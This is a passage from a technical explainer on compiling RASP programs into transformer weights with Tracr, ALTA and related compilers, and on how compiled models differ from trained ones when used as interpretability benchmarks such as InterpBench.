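To place the blocks, Tracr measures the longest path from the inputs to each one. `is_x` needs only the tokens, and `frac_prevs` needs `is_x`, so their depths are 1 and 2. A transformer layer always has attention first and the feed-forward part second. `is_x` therefore goes in the feed-forward part of layer 1, and `frac_prevs` has to wait for the attention of layer 2. The attention of layer 1 and the feed-forward part of layer 2 have nothing to do, so they add zero to the residual stream. (Lindner and colleagues count each part as a layer, which makes four.)

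Finding the smallest possible model is a hard optimisation problem, so Tracr uses a simple rule to save layers. If one depth contains only attention heads and the next only feed-forward blocks, it puts both in the same layer. For the balance of one bracket type, this places the subtraction of the two shares in the otherwise unused feed-forward part of layer 2. The model has the same two layers as `frac_prevs`, though Tracr builds a separate head for each of the two averages when one head could compute both.

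The rule misses other savings. Suppose a program has a head that reads only the input, an elementwise step on the head's result, and an unrelated elementwise step on the tokens. One layer would be enough for all three. But the unrelated step has depth 1, like the head, and Tracr adds a second layer because the steps at that depth are not all heads. The model still gives correct answers, but its layer count doesn't reliably show how many layers the algorithm needs.

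Next, Tracr gives every s-op its own dimensions of the residual stream, at right angles to all the others, and reserves them in every layer, so no block can overwrite another's result, even one the program has stopped using. The example needs 14 dimensions, 12 of them for the input. The table shows their contents for "xacx" at the end of the model.

| Dimension | bos | x | a | c | x | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
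| `tokens:bos` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | token embedding |
| `tokens:x` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | token embedding |
| `tokens:a` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | token embedding |
| `tokens:c` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | token embedding |
| `tokens:b` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | token embedding |
| `tokens:pad` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | token embedding |
| `indices:0` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | position vector |
| `indices:1` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | position vector |
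| `indices:2` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | position vector |
| `indices:3` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | position vector |
| `indices:4` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | position vector |
| `one` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | input constant |
| `is_x` | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | feed-forward, layer 1 |
| `frac_prevs` | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | attention, layer 2 |

`tokens:pad` is for a padding token, which fills inputs shorter than the maximum length. The indices start after the BOS token, so the program's position 0 is the model's second position. The last row is the output, which the unembedding reads directly.

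The compiled model's residual stream has one labelled axis for each value, which a transformer trained on the same task would not normally have. It also has more dimensions than it needs. Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to compress the 14 dimensions to six without hurting performance.

The final step turns the Craft model into standard weights. Tracr combines all feed-forward blocks in a layer into one wide block and places the heads side by side. It splits each QK matrix into a query matrix and a key matrix, and each OV matrix into a value matrix and an output matrix. A standard head divides its scores by √d_k, so the query and key matrices must include that factor to keep a score of 100 at 100. The blocks in the model determine its depth, width and head size.

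Tracr produces a model in Haiku, a neural-network library. In the project's documentation as of July 2024, Lindner and colleagues describe this model as a kind of documentation in code and expect users of other libraries to write their own adapter for the weights. Only the compiler's final step depends on Haiku, so supporting another library doesn't require changes to the earlier steps. The Haiku model returns the residual stream, the output of each layer and the attention scores along with its answer, so a user can compare every intermediate value with the program. Google does not officially support the project.

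### Counting the marked positions

The most efficient version of `selector_width` uses the BOS token. Tracr programs can't access that token, so the compiler treats `selector_width` as a basic operation and builds it from one head and one feed-forward block.

The head uses the same QK matrix as before, but with β = 1 instead of ½. The BOS token now scores 100, as much as a marked position. If a row marks w positions, 1 + w positions share the attention equally. The OV matrix copies `tokens:bos`, which is 1 at the BOS token and 0 elsewhere, so the head outputs the BOS token's share:

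$$x = \frac{1}{1+w}, \qquad w = \frac{1}{x} - 1$$

The feed-forward block computes the second formula with a step function. If a row marks two positions, the head outputs 1/3, and the block turns this into 2. If a row marks no positions, the head outputs 1 and the block outputs 0, so empty rows need no special treatment.

The head also writes a 1 at the BOS position, where the query marks nothing. Other blocks rely on that position containing only the BOS token's embedding, so the feed-forward block subtracts this 1.

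Large counts are harder to separate. A count of 20 gives 1/21 and a count of 21 gives 1/22, which differ by about 0.002. With the default steepness of 100, a ramp is 0.01 wide, so on long inputs neighbouring counts may fall on the same ramp. Users can change the steepness with `mlp_exactness`, but very high values make the weights so large that they cause numerical problems. The recommended maximum is 100.

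In the sorting program, this construction takes up layer 1. Layer 2's attention then moves the numbers, and the last feed-forward part is idle. The count has to be categorical here because the next selector uses it as a key.

### What Tracr changes in RASP

Tracr makes three changes to RASP. First, every s-op has an encoding, which is categorical unless the programmer marks it as numerical. RASP doesn't make this distinction because it doesn't deal with how a network stores values. In a network, the encoding determines which operations are possible. A selector can compare only categorical values, while averaging makes sense only for numbers. Categorical values also use more dimensions and often need an extra decoding step.

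Second, every input must begin with a BOS token. The compiler needs it for empty rows and for `selector_width`.

Third, programs can't combine selectors with `and`, `or` and `not`, except in simple cases where both selectors compare the same s-ops and a single comparison can replace them. For example, `select(tokens, tokens, <) or select(tokens, tokens, ==)` is the same as `select(tokens, tokens, <=)`. Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for all of Weiss and colleagues' tasks, but had to rewrite a few of the programs.

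### Why a head cannot compute "or"

`not` is easy on its own, since the programmer can reverse the comparison. `and` is also possible. If Tracr added the tables of two selectors, a position that both mark would score 2, a position that only one marks would score 1, and the rest would score 0. Scaling would turn these scores into 200, 100 and 0, and the BOS token's score of 1.5 into 150. Positions that both selectors mark would then receive all the attention, or the BOS token would if there were no such positions.

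The same sum fails for `or`. In the pure RASP version of `selector_width`, the selector `or0` marks every position with the same token as the query, and also position 0. For the last "e" in "eye", the scores are:

| | e (position 0) | y (position 1) | e (position 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| same token | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| position 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| sum | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| attention that `or` requires | ½ | 0 | ½ |
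| attention after scaling by 100 | 1 | 0 | about 10⁻⁴³ |

The scaling that removes the unmarked positions also removes those with only one mark. The average in the program would then be 1 instead of ½, and the count for "e" would be 1 instead of 2.

Rewriting "A or B" as "not (not A and not B)" doesn't solve the problem. The scores for "not A and not B" are −A − B, and reversing the sign gives A + B, the same sum that failed before. The construction for `and` gives correct attention only after the softmax. Its scores take three values instead of two, so they can't be used as input to another combination.

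No other table would work in this example. For a fixed query, a head's score is the sum of a part that depends on the key's token and a part that depends on the key's position. Take an "e" at position 2 as the query. In both "eye" and "yye", `or0` marks positions 0 and 2, so those two positions must have equal scores. Only the token at position 0 differs between the two strings, so the token part must be the same for "e" and "y". In "eee", `or0` marks all three positions, so the position part must be the same everywhere. But then the "y" in the middle of "eye" scores as high as the marked positions, and the head attends to it too.

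Lindner and colleagues prove a general version of this for two selectors that compare separate s-ops. A single head can compute their `or` only if one of the selectors is constant (marks everything or nothing), or if each comparison splits into a condition on the query and a condition on the key. For example, "the query is a vowel and the key is a digit" splits, but "the query equals the key" does not. They don't determine whether `or` is always possible for comparisons that do split. The proof doesn't cover selectors that share an s-op, or values that can never occur together.

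### Pairs as a workaround

A programmer can avoid combined selectors by first pairing the s-ops. Suppose a program needs `select(A, B, ==) and select(C, D, ==)`. An elementwise step can combine the two keys A and C into one s-op whose values are pairs, and another can do the same for the queries B and D. A single selector then compares the pairs:

```
select(product(A, C), product(B, D),
       lambda (a, c), (b, d): a == b and c == d)
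```

(The paper pairs A with B and C with D, so its version tests a different condition, whether A equals C and B equals D.) The method also works for `or`, since the comparison can be any function of the two pairs. It avoids the problem in the "eye" example because each combination of token and position has its own dimension, so a score no longer has to be a sum of separate parts.

This rewriting makes the compiled model larger. Two s-ops with m and n possible values need m + n dimensions when stored separately, but their pairs need m × n. With 4 letters and 5 positions, that is 20 dimensions instead of 9. With 26 letters and 100 positions, it is 2,600 instead of 126, and the feed-forward block that forms the pairs also needs 2,600 hidden units. The rewriting may also add a layer. Lindner and colleagues could have automated it, but they decided against it because of the added size and because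 the compiled model's heads would no longer correspond directly to the program's selectors.

Their program for sorting lists with duplicates avoids the combined selector in another way. It adds a small multiple of the position to each number, which makes all the numbers different, and then sorts them as usual. For [2, 1, 2], adding a third of the position gives 2, 1⅓ and 2⅔, so the first 2 comes before the second. This doesn't save any dimensions, because the shifted numbers are the keys of a selector and must therefore be categorical, with one value for each combination of number and position. The listing in the paper mistakenly adds the whole position instead of a small multiple. For [3, 1, 2], the keys would be 3, 2 and 4, apart from a constant and a common factor, and the output would be [1, 3, 2].

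### Settings and errors

Besides the encodings, the user has to choose the vocabulary, the maximum length and whether attention is causal. A compiled model implements the program only for inputs within the chosen vocabulary and length. Each additional token or position adds a dimension to the embedding, and further dimensions to every categorical variable whose list of values grows with it. Compilation stops with an error if the vocabulary contains the name of the BOS or padding token.

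Compiled models have no causal mask unless the user asks for one. Tracr can also run the program with a mask before compiling, so the user can check how causal attention affects it. The BOS token comes first, so every position can still attend to it under the mask.

Most unsupported programs produce an error message, but some compile and then give wrong answers:

| Problem in the program | Result | Remedy |
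|---|---|---|
| numerical keys or queries in a selector | error | make them categorical |
| average of values other than 0 and 1 | error | average true-or-false properties |
| numerical aggregation with a default other than 0 | error | find empty rows with `selector_width` |
| non-linear function of two numerical s-ops | error | make them categorical |
| output that doesn't depend on `tokens` | error | include `tokens` in the program |
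| categorical aggregation over several different values | wrong answers | mark at most one position per row |
| later step on an average missing from the value list | possibly wrong answers | compare results with the program |

Some ordinary RASP code fails these checks. For instance, a numerical aggregation can't use −1 as its default for empty rows, and `aggregate(before, indices + 1)` doesn't compile as a numerical s-op because it averages numbers other than 0 and 1.

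Negative numbers may cause another silent error. When Tracr's code converts a categorical value to a number, it applies the ReLU after the lookup, so a function that maps a token to −1 would write 0 instead.

Tracr has a function that checks a program before compilation. Given only the program, it looks for encodings and defaults that the compiler can't handle. Given a sample input too, it runs the program and reports aggregations that mix several categorical values. That check covers only the input provided, so a faulty selector may mark one position per row on a list without duplicates and pass. It is safer to run the program and the compiled model on many inputs and compare the results. If the vocabulary is small and the inputs are short, a user can try every possible input.

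## Compiling programs that Tracr cannot handle

Tracr cannot compile a loop that runs until some condition holds, and its models accept only a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length. Its selectors either mark a position or don't, while a trained head may give one position 70% of its attention and another 30%. A compiled model returns one answer per position instead of probabilities over possible answers. Functions of many variables make the model very large.

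Other compilers remove some of these limits, mostly the one on loops.

### ALTA runs one layer many times

*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presents a language and a compiler for transformers that run the same layer repeatedly, so each pass is one step of a loop. The model can run for a fixed number of passes or stop when a chosen variable reaches a given value.

An ALTA program consists of variables, attention heads and an update function. This condensed version of one of the paper's examples computes parity, which is 1 if the input contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise:

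```python
variables = {
    "parity": var(2, input_init_fn=lambda t: 0 if t == START else t),
    "done":   var(2, input_init_fn=lambda t: t == START),
}
heads = {
    "parity_left": v_relative("parity", -1),
    "done_left":   v_relative("done", -1),
}
def update(z):
    if z["done_left"] == 1 and z["done"] == 0:
        z["parity"] = z["parity"] ^ z["parity_left"]
        z["done"] = 1
```

Each head reads a variable from the position to its left, and `^` gives 1 if two bits differ. A position waits until its left neighbour is done, then combines the neighbour's parity with its own bit. For the input 1, 0, 1, the values of `parity` are:

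| | START | 1 | 0 | 1 | Positions done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| at the start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | START |
| after pass 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | first 2 |
| after pass 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | first 3 |
| after pass 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | all |

The compiler turns the update function into rules, such as "if `done` is 0, `done_left` is 1, `parity_left` is 1 and `parity` is 0, set `parity` to 1". Each rule becomes one hidden unit. If z_c is the dimension for condition c, a rule with N conditions computes

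$$h = \min\left(1,\ \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_{c=1}^{N} z_c + 1 - N\right)\right)$$

The unit's output is 1 if all the conditions hold and 0 otherwise. When the unit is active, the second matrix subtracts the old value from the residual stream and adds the new one. Tracr uses almost the same unit for pairs of values, but ALTA builds units only for combinations that change something. The parity program needs seven units: two to flip `parity`, one to set `done`, and four to clear the heads' outputs before the next pass.

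The saving is much larger for functions of many variables. To recognise 1,000 five-letter words, a full lookup table needs 26⁵ (about 12 million) rows, while ALTA needs 1,000 rules. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) reduces the size further by storing a two-valued variable in one dimension instead of two. It also uses two rules to raise or lower a running sum by 1, whatever the sum's current value.

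ALTA's heads select positions whose key equals the query or belongs to a set in the query. A programmer can't supply another comparison, but the update function can compute suitable keys and queries in an earlier pass. Attention is still binary, and Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that ALTA has little support for numerical computation or probabilistic outputs. The vocabulary is still finite, but a program that uses only relative positions, like the one above, has no built-in maximum input length.

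### Addition and SCAN

The addition program keeps a pointer to the current digit of each number and another to the position of the next output digit. In each pass it adds the two digits and the carry, writes the last digit of the sum and moves the pointers left. For 34 + 56, it first adds 4 and 6, writes 0 and carries 1, and then adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The program has 884 rules and six heads, and needs one more pass for each additional digit. The compiled model was correct on every sampled pair of numbers with up to 50 digits.

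SCAN is a benchmark in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions such as JUMP JUMP. Its harder versions test models on longer commands or new combinations of familiar words. The ALTA program first parses the command into a tree. It puts "jump" on a stack, replaces it with a symbol for a phrase, adds "twice", and combines the two into a larger phrase. It then goes through the tree and writes out the actions. The program stores the stack and the tree in extra input tokens.

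The compiled model solves every example in SCAN. It has 13 heads and fewer than 2,000 hidden units, although the program's variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values. Because the program works in small steps, the longest examples take up to 512 passes.

### Solutions that training does not find

Compiled weights prove that a transformer can solve a task, but ordinary training may not produce them. Shaw and colleagues also trained transformers on examples of SCAN commands and their correct actions. Two layers were enough to fit the training set, but all the models did poorly on the harder test sets, and adding layers didn't help.

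They studied this gap more closely for parity, using three programs. The first is the sequential program above, the second does the same with numbered positions, and the third needs only one layer to count the 1s and check whether the count is odd. For each program, they recorded all variables before and after every feed-forward step, trained a feed-forward network to reproduce these steps, and compiled the rest of the transformer. This is called trace supervision. Training inputs had up to 20 digits and test inputs up to 40. Guessing would score about 50%.

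| Training | Up to 20 digits | Over 20 digits | Over 20 ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces, sequential, relative positions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Traces, sequential, numbered positions | 100% | 52% | 51% |
| Traces, counting | 100% | 78% | 50% |
| Ordinary, 8 shared layers, relative positions | 100% | 65% | 52% |
| Ordinary, 40 shared layers, relative positions | 100% | 54% | 48% |

The 40-layer model had enough passes to run the sequential program on every test input, but it didn't learn to. The ordinarily trained models behaved more like the counting program. Those with relative positions did better than chance on some longer inputs only because those inputs had counts of 1s that had also occurred in training. This similarity doesn't prove that the models counted internally. The perfect score in the first row is also limited evidence, since the attention heads were compiled and only the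 feed-forward part had to be learned.

The failures with traces are predictable from the programs. Shaw and colleagues removed every rule that the training inputs never used, and reset the initial values for positions that never occurred in training. The reduced programs still solved the whole training set but failed on the same kinds of longer inputs as the networks. The counting program, for example, lost its rules for counts above 20, which no training input used.

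A theorem in the paper makes this more precise for the feed-forward layer when the training loss also penalises large weights. If fitting the training data requires every rule and every condition, a small change to any single compiled weight increases the loss. The theorem doesn't show how to reach this solution, so training may still end at a different one.

The sequential program has seven rules and the reduced counting program has 31, so ordinary training didn't favour the program with fewer rules. Shaw and colleagues suspect that training favours solutions with fewer layers, which would also fit the results on SCAN.

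### Putting the program in the input

*Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput et al., 2023) builds a general processor into the transformer's weights and puts the program in the input. The input contains commands, memory and a scratchpad for the current calculation. The output of each pass becomes the input of the next.

One version of the processor has a single instruction, SUBLEQ(a, b, c). It subtracts the value at address a from the value at address b, stores the result at b, and jumps to instruction c if the result is zero or negative. With unlimited memory, this instruction is enough to write any program. If address a contains 5 and address b contains 3, the transformer works as follows:

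1. It copies the current instruction into the scratchpad.
2. It copies the 5 and the 3 into the scratchpad.
3. Feed-forward layers calculate 3 − 5 = −2.
4. It writes −2 to address b.
5. Because −2 is negative, it sets the program counter to c, where the next pass begins.

Every address is a different vector of +1s and −1s, which has a larger dot product with itself than with any other address. To read from an address, the scratchpad uses that address as its query. The scratchpad's own key contains the same address, so the head divides its attention equally between the scratchpad and the memory position. If the scratchpad contains v and the memory position w, the head returns their average. A feed-forward layer then recovers w:

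$$v + 2\cdot\frac{v+w}{2} - 2v = w$$

The processor has nine layers and two heads. A longer program needs a longer input and more passes, but no more layers. With more powerful instructions, 13 layers can invert matrices or train a small neural network by gradient descent. ALTA can run SUBLEQ with only three layers per instruction, but its number of hidden units grows with the cube of the number of possible memory values, while the looped transformer's grows with the logarithm. *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (2024) proves that 23 feed-forward layers in a loop, without attention, are enough for a processor of this kind.

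*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* deals with tasks that a model must learn from examples in its input. The input might show that "the program was translated by a compiler" becomes "translated (a compiler, the program)", and the model has to convert the next sentence in the same way. In PSL, the paper's language, such a procedure is a list of productions. Each production has a condition, which checks whether certain variables have certain values, and an action, which writes new values. The productions run in order, repeatedly, until the task is finished.

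Suppose the next sentence is "Rex was chased by Tom" and the output so far is "chased (". A simplified production for the next step would be:

```
if   the next output slot is "agent"
and  a word in the new sentence has the role "agent"
then output that word
```

The result is "Tom". In the transformer, the condition becomes a match between a query and a key, and the action writes the value. The compilers first translate a PSL program into symbolic queries, keys and values, and then into weight matrices. PSL is Turing-complete, but it needs a modified transformer with only attention layers and discrete attention.

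### Adding compiled algorithms to a language model

Combining a compiled algorithm with a pretrained language model avoids two of Tracr's limits, because the pretrained model already outputs probabilities and has a large vocabulary.

In *Mastering Symbolic Operations*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2023) attach compiled modules to a language model and call the method Neural Comprehension. When a calculation comes up, a switch turns on the module. The module gives its answer a score of 1, which is higher than any probability from the language model, so the module's token appears in the output. In the paper's example, a language model calculates 364425 − 216582 as 148843, and the subtraction module corrects this to 147843.

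They tested three language models on arithmetic word problems with large numbers. The table gives average accuracy for step-by-step reasoning in text, for PAL (in which the model writes Python code for an interpreter to run) and for the compiled modules.

| Problems | Reasoning in text | PAL | Compiled modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 18.8% | 20.8% | 21.2% |
| Subtraction | 12.0% | 14.1% | 15.6% |
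| Both | 9.3% | 14.8% | 22.2% |

PAL was better only on addition with the smallest model, where it scored 18.7% against 12.5%. The largest gain, on problems with both operations, is less certain than it looks. The individual scores on these problems are all multiples of 1/18, so there may have been only 18 of them. The modules made the models 1% to 3% slower. According to *Algorithmic Language Models with Neurally Compiled Libraries* (2024), this kind of calculator is limited to very simple problems because it writes the answer out directly.

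In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) criticise the method's handwritten rules for choosing between model and module, and question whether it has any advantage over running ordinary code. They instead train the language model itself to represent the compiled program's variables. During fine-tuning, a linear map translates GPT-2-large's residual stream into that of a Tracr model, and the training loss penalises differences between the two. The loss also keeps the model's predictions on ordinary text close to the original ones. They also swap the rest of the model's residual stream with that of another training example, to make the model use the translated variables.

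On test data like the training data, the model scored 99.9% on checking brackets, 99.2% on counting and 95.0% on addition. Fine-tuning without the compiled program did slightly better on all three (100.0%, 99.8% and 99.7%). Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage stayed within 0.1 points of the original 58.8%. The results on unfamiliar inputs were mixed:

| Test | Can the compiled model solve it? | Tracr-Injection | Fine-tuning |
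|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets, last one missing | yes | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Brackets, 3 times as long | no | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| Brackets, new type | no | 99.1% | 84.3% |
| Addition, carrying through every digit | yes | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Addition, four digits | no | 0.9% | 6.6% |
| Addition, decimals | no | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Counting "x", no other letters | yes | 21.9% | 33.3% |
| Counting "x", 3 times as long | no | 2.8% | 3.5% |
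| Counting "x", with "z" in place of "y" | yes | 4.6% | 3.0% |

The counting program ignores every letter except "x", so replacing "y" with "z" should make no difference. But accuracy fell from 99.2% to 4.6%, so the model did not learn the program's general rule.

The gains on brackets don't clearly come from the program either. The compiled model itself can't solve two of the three bracket tests, and the third contains only unbalanced strings, so a model that tends to answer "no" would do well on it. There is better evidence that the model uses the injected variables on familiar inputs. For brackets, Vergara-Browne and Soto found that adding noise to the directions that encode these variables did more damage than adding noise to random directions. They ran each experiment only once.

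### Compilers for current language models

Many recent language models don't fit Tracr's constructions, which rely on bias terms in the feed-forward layers, absolute position vectors and a residual stream without normalisation. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) names widely used designs that break each of these assumptions. The paper's compiler writes exact circuits into pretrained weights without training.

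Several related projects use Qwen3.5, a family of pretrained language models. QwenPU and Qwenputer compile a processor into the 4B version, and qwenFS adds a file system. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) extends QwenPU to compile a trained neural network into extra layers of the host model. It limits the trained network's width and connections so that the host can reproduce the network's calculations exactly at the available numerical precision.

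Language models can also write weights themselves. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), they received the description and source code of a game and wrote the weights of a network to play it. In one of these networks, only 815 of the 20,486 weights were non-zero. All the models scored higher when they wrote ordinary code instead.

*Program-as-Weights* (2026) uses "compiler" in a different sense, to mean a neural network that reads a specification in plain language and generates a small set of additional weights for a frozen language model. These weights don't implement a known sequence of steps, so they can't serve as ground truth for interpretability.

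### Choosing a compiler

| System | Loops | Attention | Size of the model | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr | no | near-binary softmax | more layers for longer programs | public |
| ALTA | yes | near-binary softmax, optional relative positions | one reused layer, 7 hidden units for parity and under 2,000 for SCAN | public |
| Looped transformer | yes | softmax lookup by address | 9 to 13 reused layers | weight matrices in the paper |
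| PSL | yes | discrete | attention layers only | paper describes compilers and a simulator |
| Neural Comprehension | no loops inside a module | Tracr modules beside the language model's own attention | language model plus modules at most 1/1,000 the size of GPT-3 | public |
| Tracr-Injection | no | GPT-2's own | same as GPT-2-large | public |

Tracr is probably the easiest choice for testing an interpretability method on short inputs, because each operation has its own place in the model. ALTA is better for algorithms that repeat a step or combine many variables, but its heads run in every pass, so a researcher has to record when a component matters as well as where it is. The looped transformer is most useful for proving how small a general-purpose model can be, and PSL for studying how a model could learn a pattern from an example in its input.

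If the only goal is correct arithmetic and the language model can write code, running that code is simpler than adding compiled modules. Tracr-Injection puts known variables into a pretrained model, but researchers should check that the model follows the program on new inputs before treating the program as ground truth.

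## Comparing compiled models with trained ones and making them more alike

Ordinary training would almost never produce the weights of a Tracr model, so an interpretability tool's results on compiled models may not carry over to trained ones. Researchers have tried to address this either by changing the compiled weights without changing the program they implement, or by training a new network to follow the program.

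### Seven differences

| Difference | Cause in Tracr | Possible effect on a tool | After a rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| each feature has its own axis | Craft gives every value a named dimension | reading single dimensions works, though it often fails in trained models | gone |
| each variable has its own subspace in every layer | Tracr reserves the dimensions for the whole network | probes and dictionary methods face no interference | remains |
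| near-binary attention | Tracr multiplies the scores by 100 | attention patterns are easy to read, but gradients mislead | remains |
| no layer normalisation | Tracr leaves it out of the architecture | splitting a component's input into separate contributions is exact | remains |
| idle layers | attention and feed-forward parts have to alternate, and the placement rule misses savings | a circuit search can easily reject components that only write zeros | remains |
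| lookup tables in feed-forward layers | Tracr builds hidden units for particular pairs or ranges of values | single neurons have clear meanings, but gradients are often zero | remains |
| mostly zero weights | Tracr fills in only the entries that the program needs | removing small weights exposes the mechanism | mostly gone |

The reserved subspaces matter most for linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a variable from a model's activations. Researchers often take a probe's success in a layer as a sign that the layer represents the variable. In a Tracr model, a variable stays readable until the last layer, even if the program used it only once near the start, so a probe's accuracy in later layers doesn't show where the model uses the variable.

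Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* that, because Tracr models have no layer normalisation, a fixed linear map connects one component's output to another's input. Multiplying two weight matrices therefore shows exactly what the second component can read from the first. In an ordinary transformer, the product shows this only up to a scale factor that varies with the normalisation.

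Some tools estimate the effect of a change without making it, by multiplying the change by the gradient as if the network were linear. Near-binary attention makes these estimates unreliable. The slope of an attention weight A with respect to its own score is A(1 − A). In the model that computes the share of "x" tokens so far, the head at the "a" in "xacx" divides its attention equally between two marked positions, so the slope is ¼. Removing one of the marks lowers that position's score by 100, so the estimated change in its attention weight is −25, while the true change is −½.

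At the first "x", only one position has a mark, and the slope is about 2 × 10⁻²², so the estimated effect of removing the mark is practically zero. Removing it actually lowers the weight from 1 to 0, because all the attention moves to the BOS token. The staircase functions in the feed-forward layers cause similar errors because they are flat at every value on Tracr's list.

### What a user can change cheaply

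Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the residual stream to hide the named axes. The user picks a random orthogonal matrix R, multiplies every matrix that writes to the stream by R, and multiplies every matrix W that reads from it by the transpose of R. Each component then receives the same input as before:

$$(xR)(R^{\top}W) = xW$$

If R rotates the dimensions `is_x` and `frac_prevs` by 45 degrees, the two new dimensions contain (`is_x` + `frac_prevs`)/√2 and (`frac_prevs` − `is_x`)/√2. At the last "x" in "xacx", where `is_x` is 1 and `frac_prevs` is ½, their values are 1.06 and −0.35. Neither new dimension represents a single variable, but a linear probe can still recover both variables exactly.

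A rotation also makes a good test of a tool. If the tool gives a different answer afterwards, it was relying on the axes.

The rotation doesn't change anything inside the components, including attention patterns and hidden units, and idle layers still write zeros. It removes most of the zeros in the other matrices but preserves each matrix's rank, so a tool that looks for low-rank structure can still find it easily.

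The attention is also easy to soften, because the factor of 100 is only a default. With a factor of 10, the head at the "a" would output 0.498 instead of ½, and the slope at the first "x" would rise to about 0.007. But the marked positions would still receive equal attention.

The remaining differences are harder to remove. Lindner and colleagues propose training each layer separately before assembling the model, or compressing the residual stream so that variables must share dimensions. But compression can change the model's algorithm, in which case the program no longer describes the model exactly.

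Lindner and colleagues consider success on compiled models a minimum requirement for a tool, not full validation. They expect that compiled models will always be simpler than real ones and will fit existing ideas about transformers more easily.

### Training a network to follow a program

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train a new transformer by gradient descent, using the compiled model as a guide. Their method, strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), extends the earlier interchange intervention training (IIT).

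The first step is to match the components of the Tracr model with those of the new model. Each head that the program uses is paired with a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new model, and each feed-forward layer is paired with the one at the same depth. The new model has up to four heads per layer, while a Tracr model usually has one or two, so some of the new model's heads are unpaired. These heads are outside the circuit and should not affect the answer.

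Training uses pairs of inputs, a base b and a source s. Let T be the new model, C the compiled one and y_b the correct output for the base. T_V(b, s) is the output of T on the base when component V has the activation it would have on the source. The loss has three terms:

$$L_{\text{behaviour}} = \mathrm{loss}\big(T(b),\ y_b\big)$$

$$L_{\text{IIT}} = \mathrm{loss}\big(T_{V'}(b,s),\ C_V(b,s)\big)$$

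$$L_{\text{strict}} = \mathrm{loss}\big(T_U(b,s),\ y_b\big)$$

V is a component of the compiled model, V′ is its counterpart in the new model, and U is a component without a counterpart. The loss is cross-entropy for symbols and squared error for numbers.

The sorting program illustrates what the terms require. In the compiled model, layer 1's feed-forward part writes each number's target position, and layer 2's attention moves the number there. The last column of the table shows the result when the targets come from the source.

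| | Base | Source | Base with the source's targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | [3, 1, 2] | [1, 2, 3] | [3, 1, 2] |
| Targets | 2, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Output | [1, 2, 3] | [1, 2, 3] | [3, 1, 2] |

The behaviour loss trains the new model to output [1, 2, 3] when there is no swap. The IIT loss trains it to output [3, 1, 2] after a swap in the feed-forward part of layer 1. That output is not sorted, and neither input produces it without a swap, so a network that sorts by a different method would probably fail this test. The strictness loss trains the model to still output [1, 2, 3] after a swap in a head that has no partner.

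IIT never swaps the components outside the circuit, so they can affect the answer without raising the loss. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes 3x + 2 and has three nodes, only one of them in the circuit. The other two could add x and subtract x, which cancel out as long as neither node is swapped. But if the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, swapping the adding node's value changes the output from 5 to 9, and the strictness loss penalises this change.

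Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) point out in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* that even the strict version can fail to detect when supposedly unused components contribute to the output, because it swaps only one of them at a time. Two unused heads could both duplicate the work of the head in the circuit, and a later layer could compare the three results and ignore any one that differs. Swapping any one head would then leave the output unchanged, even though the extra heads contribute to it. They therefore include each unused component in the swap with a probability of 50%, so that sometimes all of them change together.

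Anders and Garriga-Alonso also changed how the optimiser handles the loss. Gupta and colleagues had updated the weights three times per batch, once for each term of the loss, because adding the terms together gave worse results. Anders and Garriga-Alonso got the sum to work by making the optimiser discount past gradients faster. Gupta and colleagues adopted both changes for the models they added later.

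### What InterpBench contains

InterpBench has 86 models, and 85 of them follow RASP programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 come from *TracrBench*. The program that removes repeated neighbours is listed under both the main and the additional models, so there may be only 84 different programs. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the 85 models in their main evaluation and added the other 69 afterwards.

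Many of the later programs only apply a function such as a square or a cosine to each number. This doesn't require attention, so these programs are of little use for testing whether a tool can follow information from one position to another.

The remaining model performs indirect object identification, which means completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Earlier researchers had proposed a circuit for this task in the language model GPT-2 small. Gupta and colleagues trained a network with six layers and four heads per layer to follow a simplified version of that circuit. One part finds the repeated name, another passes on its position, and a third raises the scores of all the other names.

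For the 16 main models, training continued until every tested swap had the right effect on new inputs. Training used 20,000 to 120,000 random inputs per program and usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics processor. The later models came close to this standard. The model that counts how often each token occurs always gives the right answer when nothing is swapped, matches the compiled model on 99.92% of swaps inside the circuit, and keeps its answer on 99.62% of swaps outside it.

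The labels identify which heads and feed-forward layers belong to the circuit, but not how these components represent their variables. They don't even show whether a head contributes through the positions it attends to or the values it copies. The labels alone are therefore not enough to score a tool meant to find the direction of a particular variable.

### Do the trained models follow their programs?

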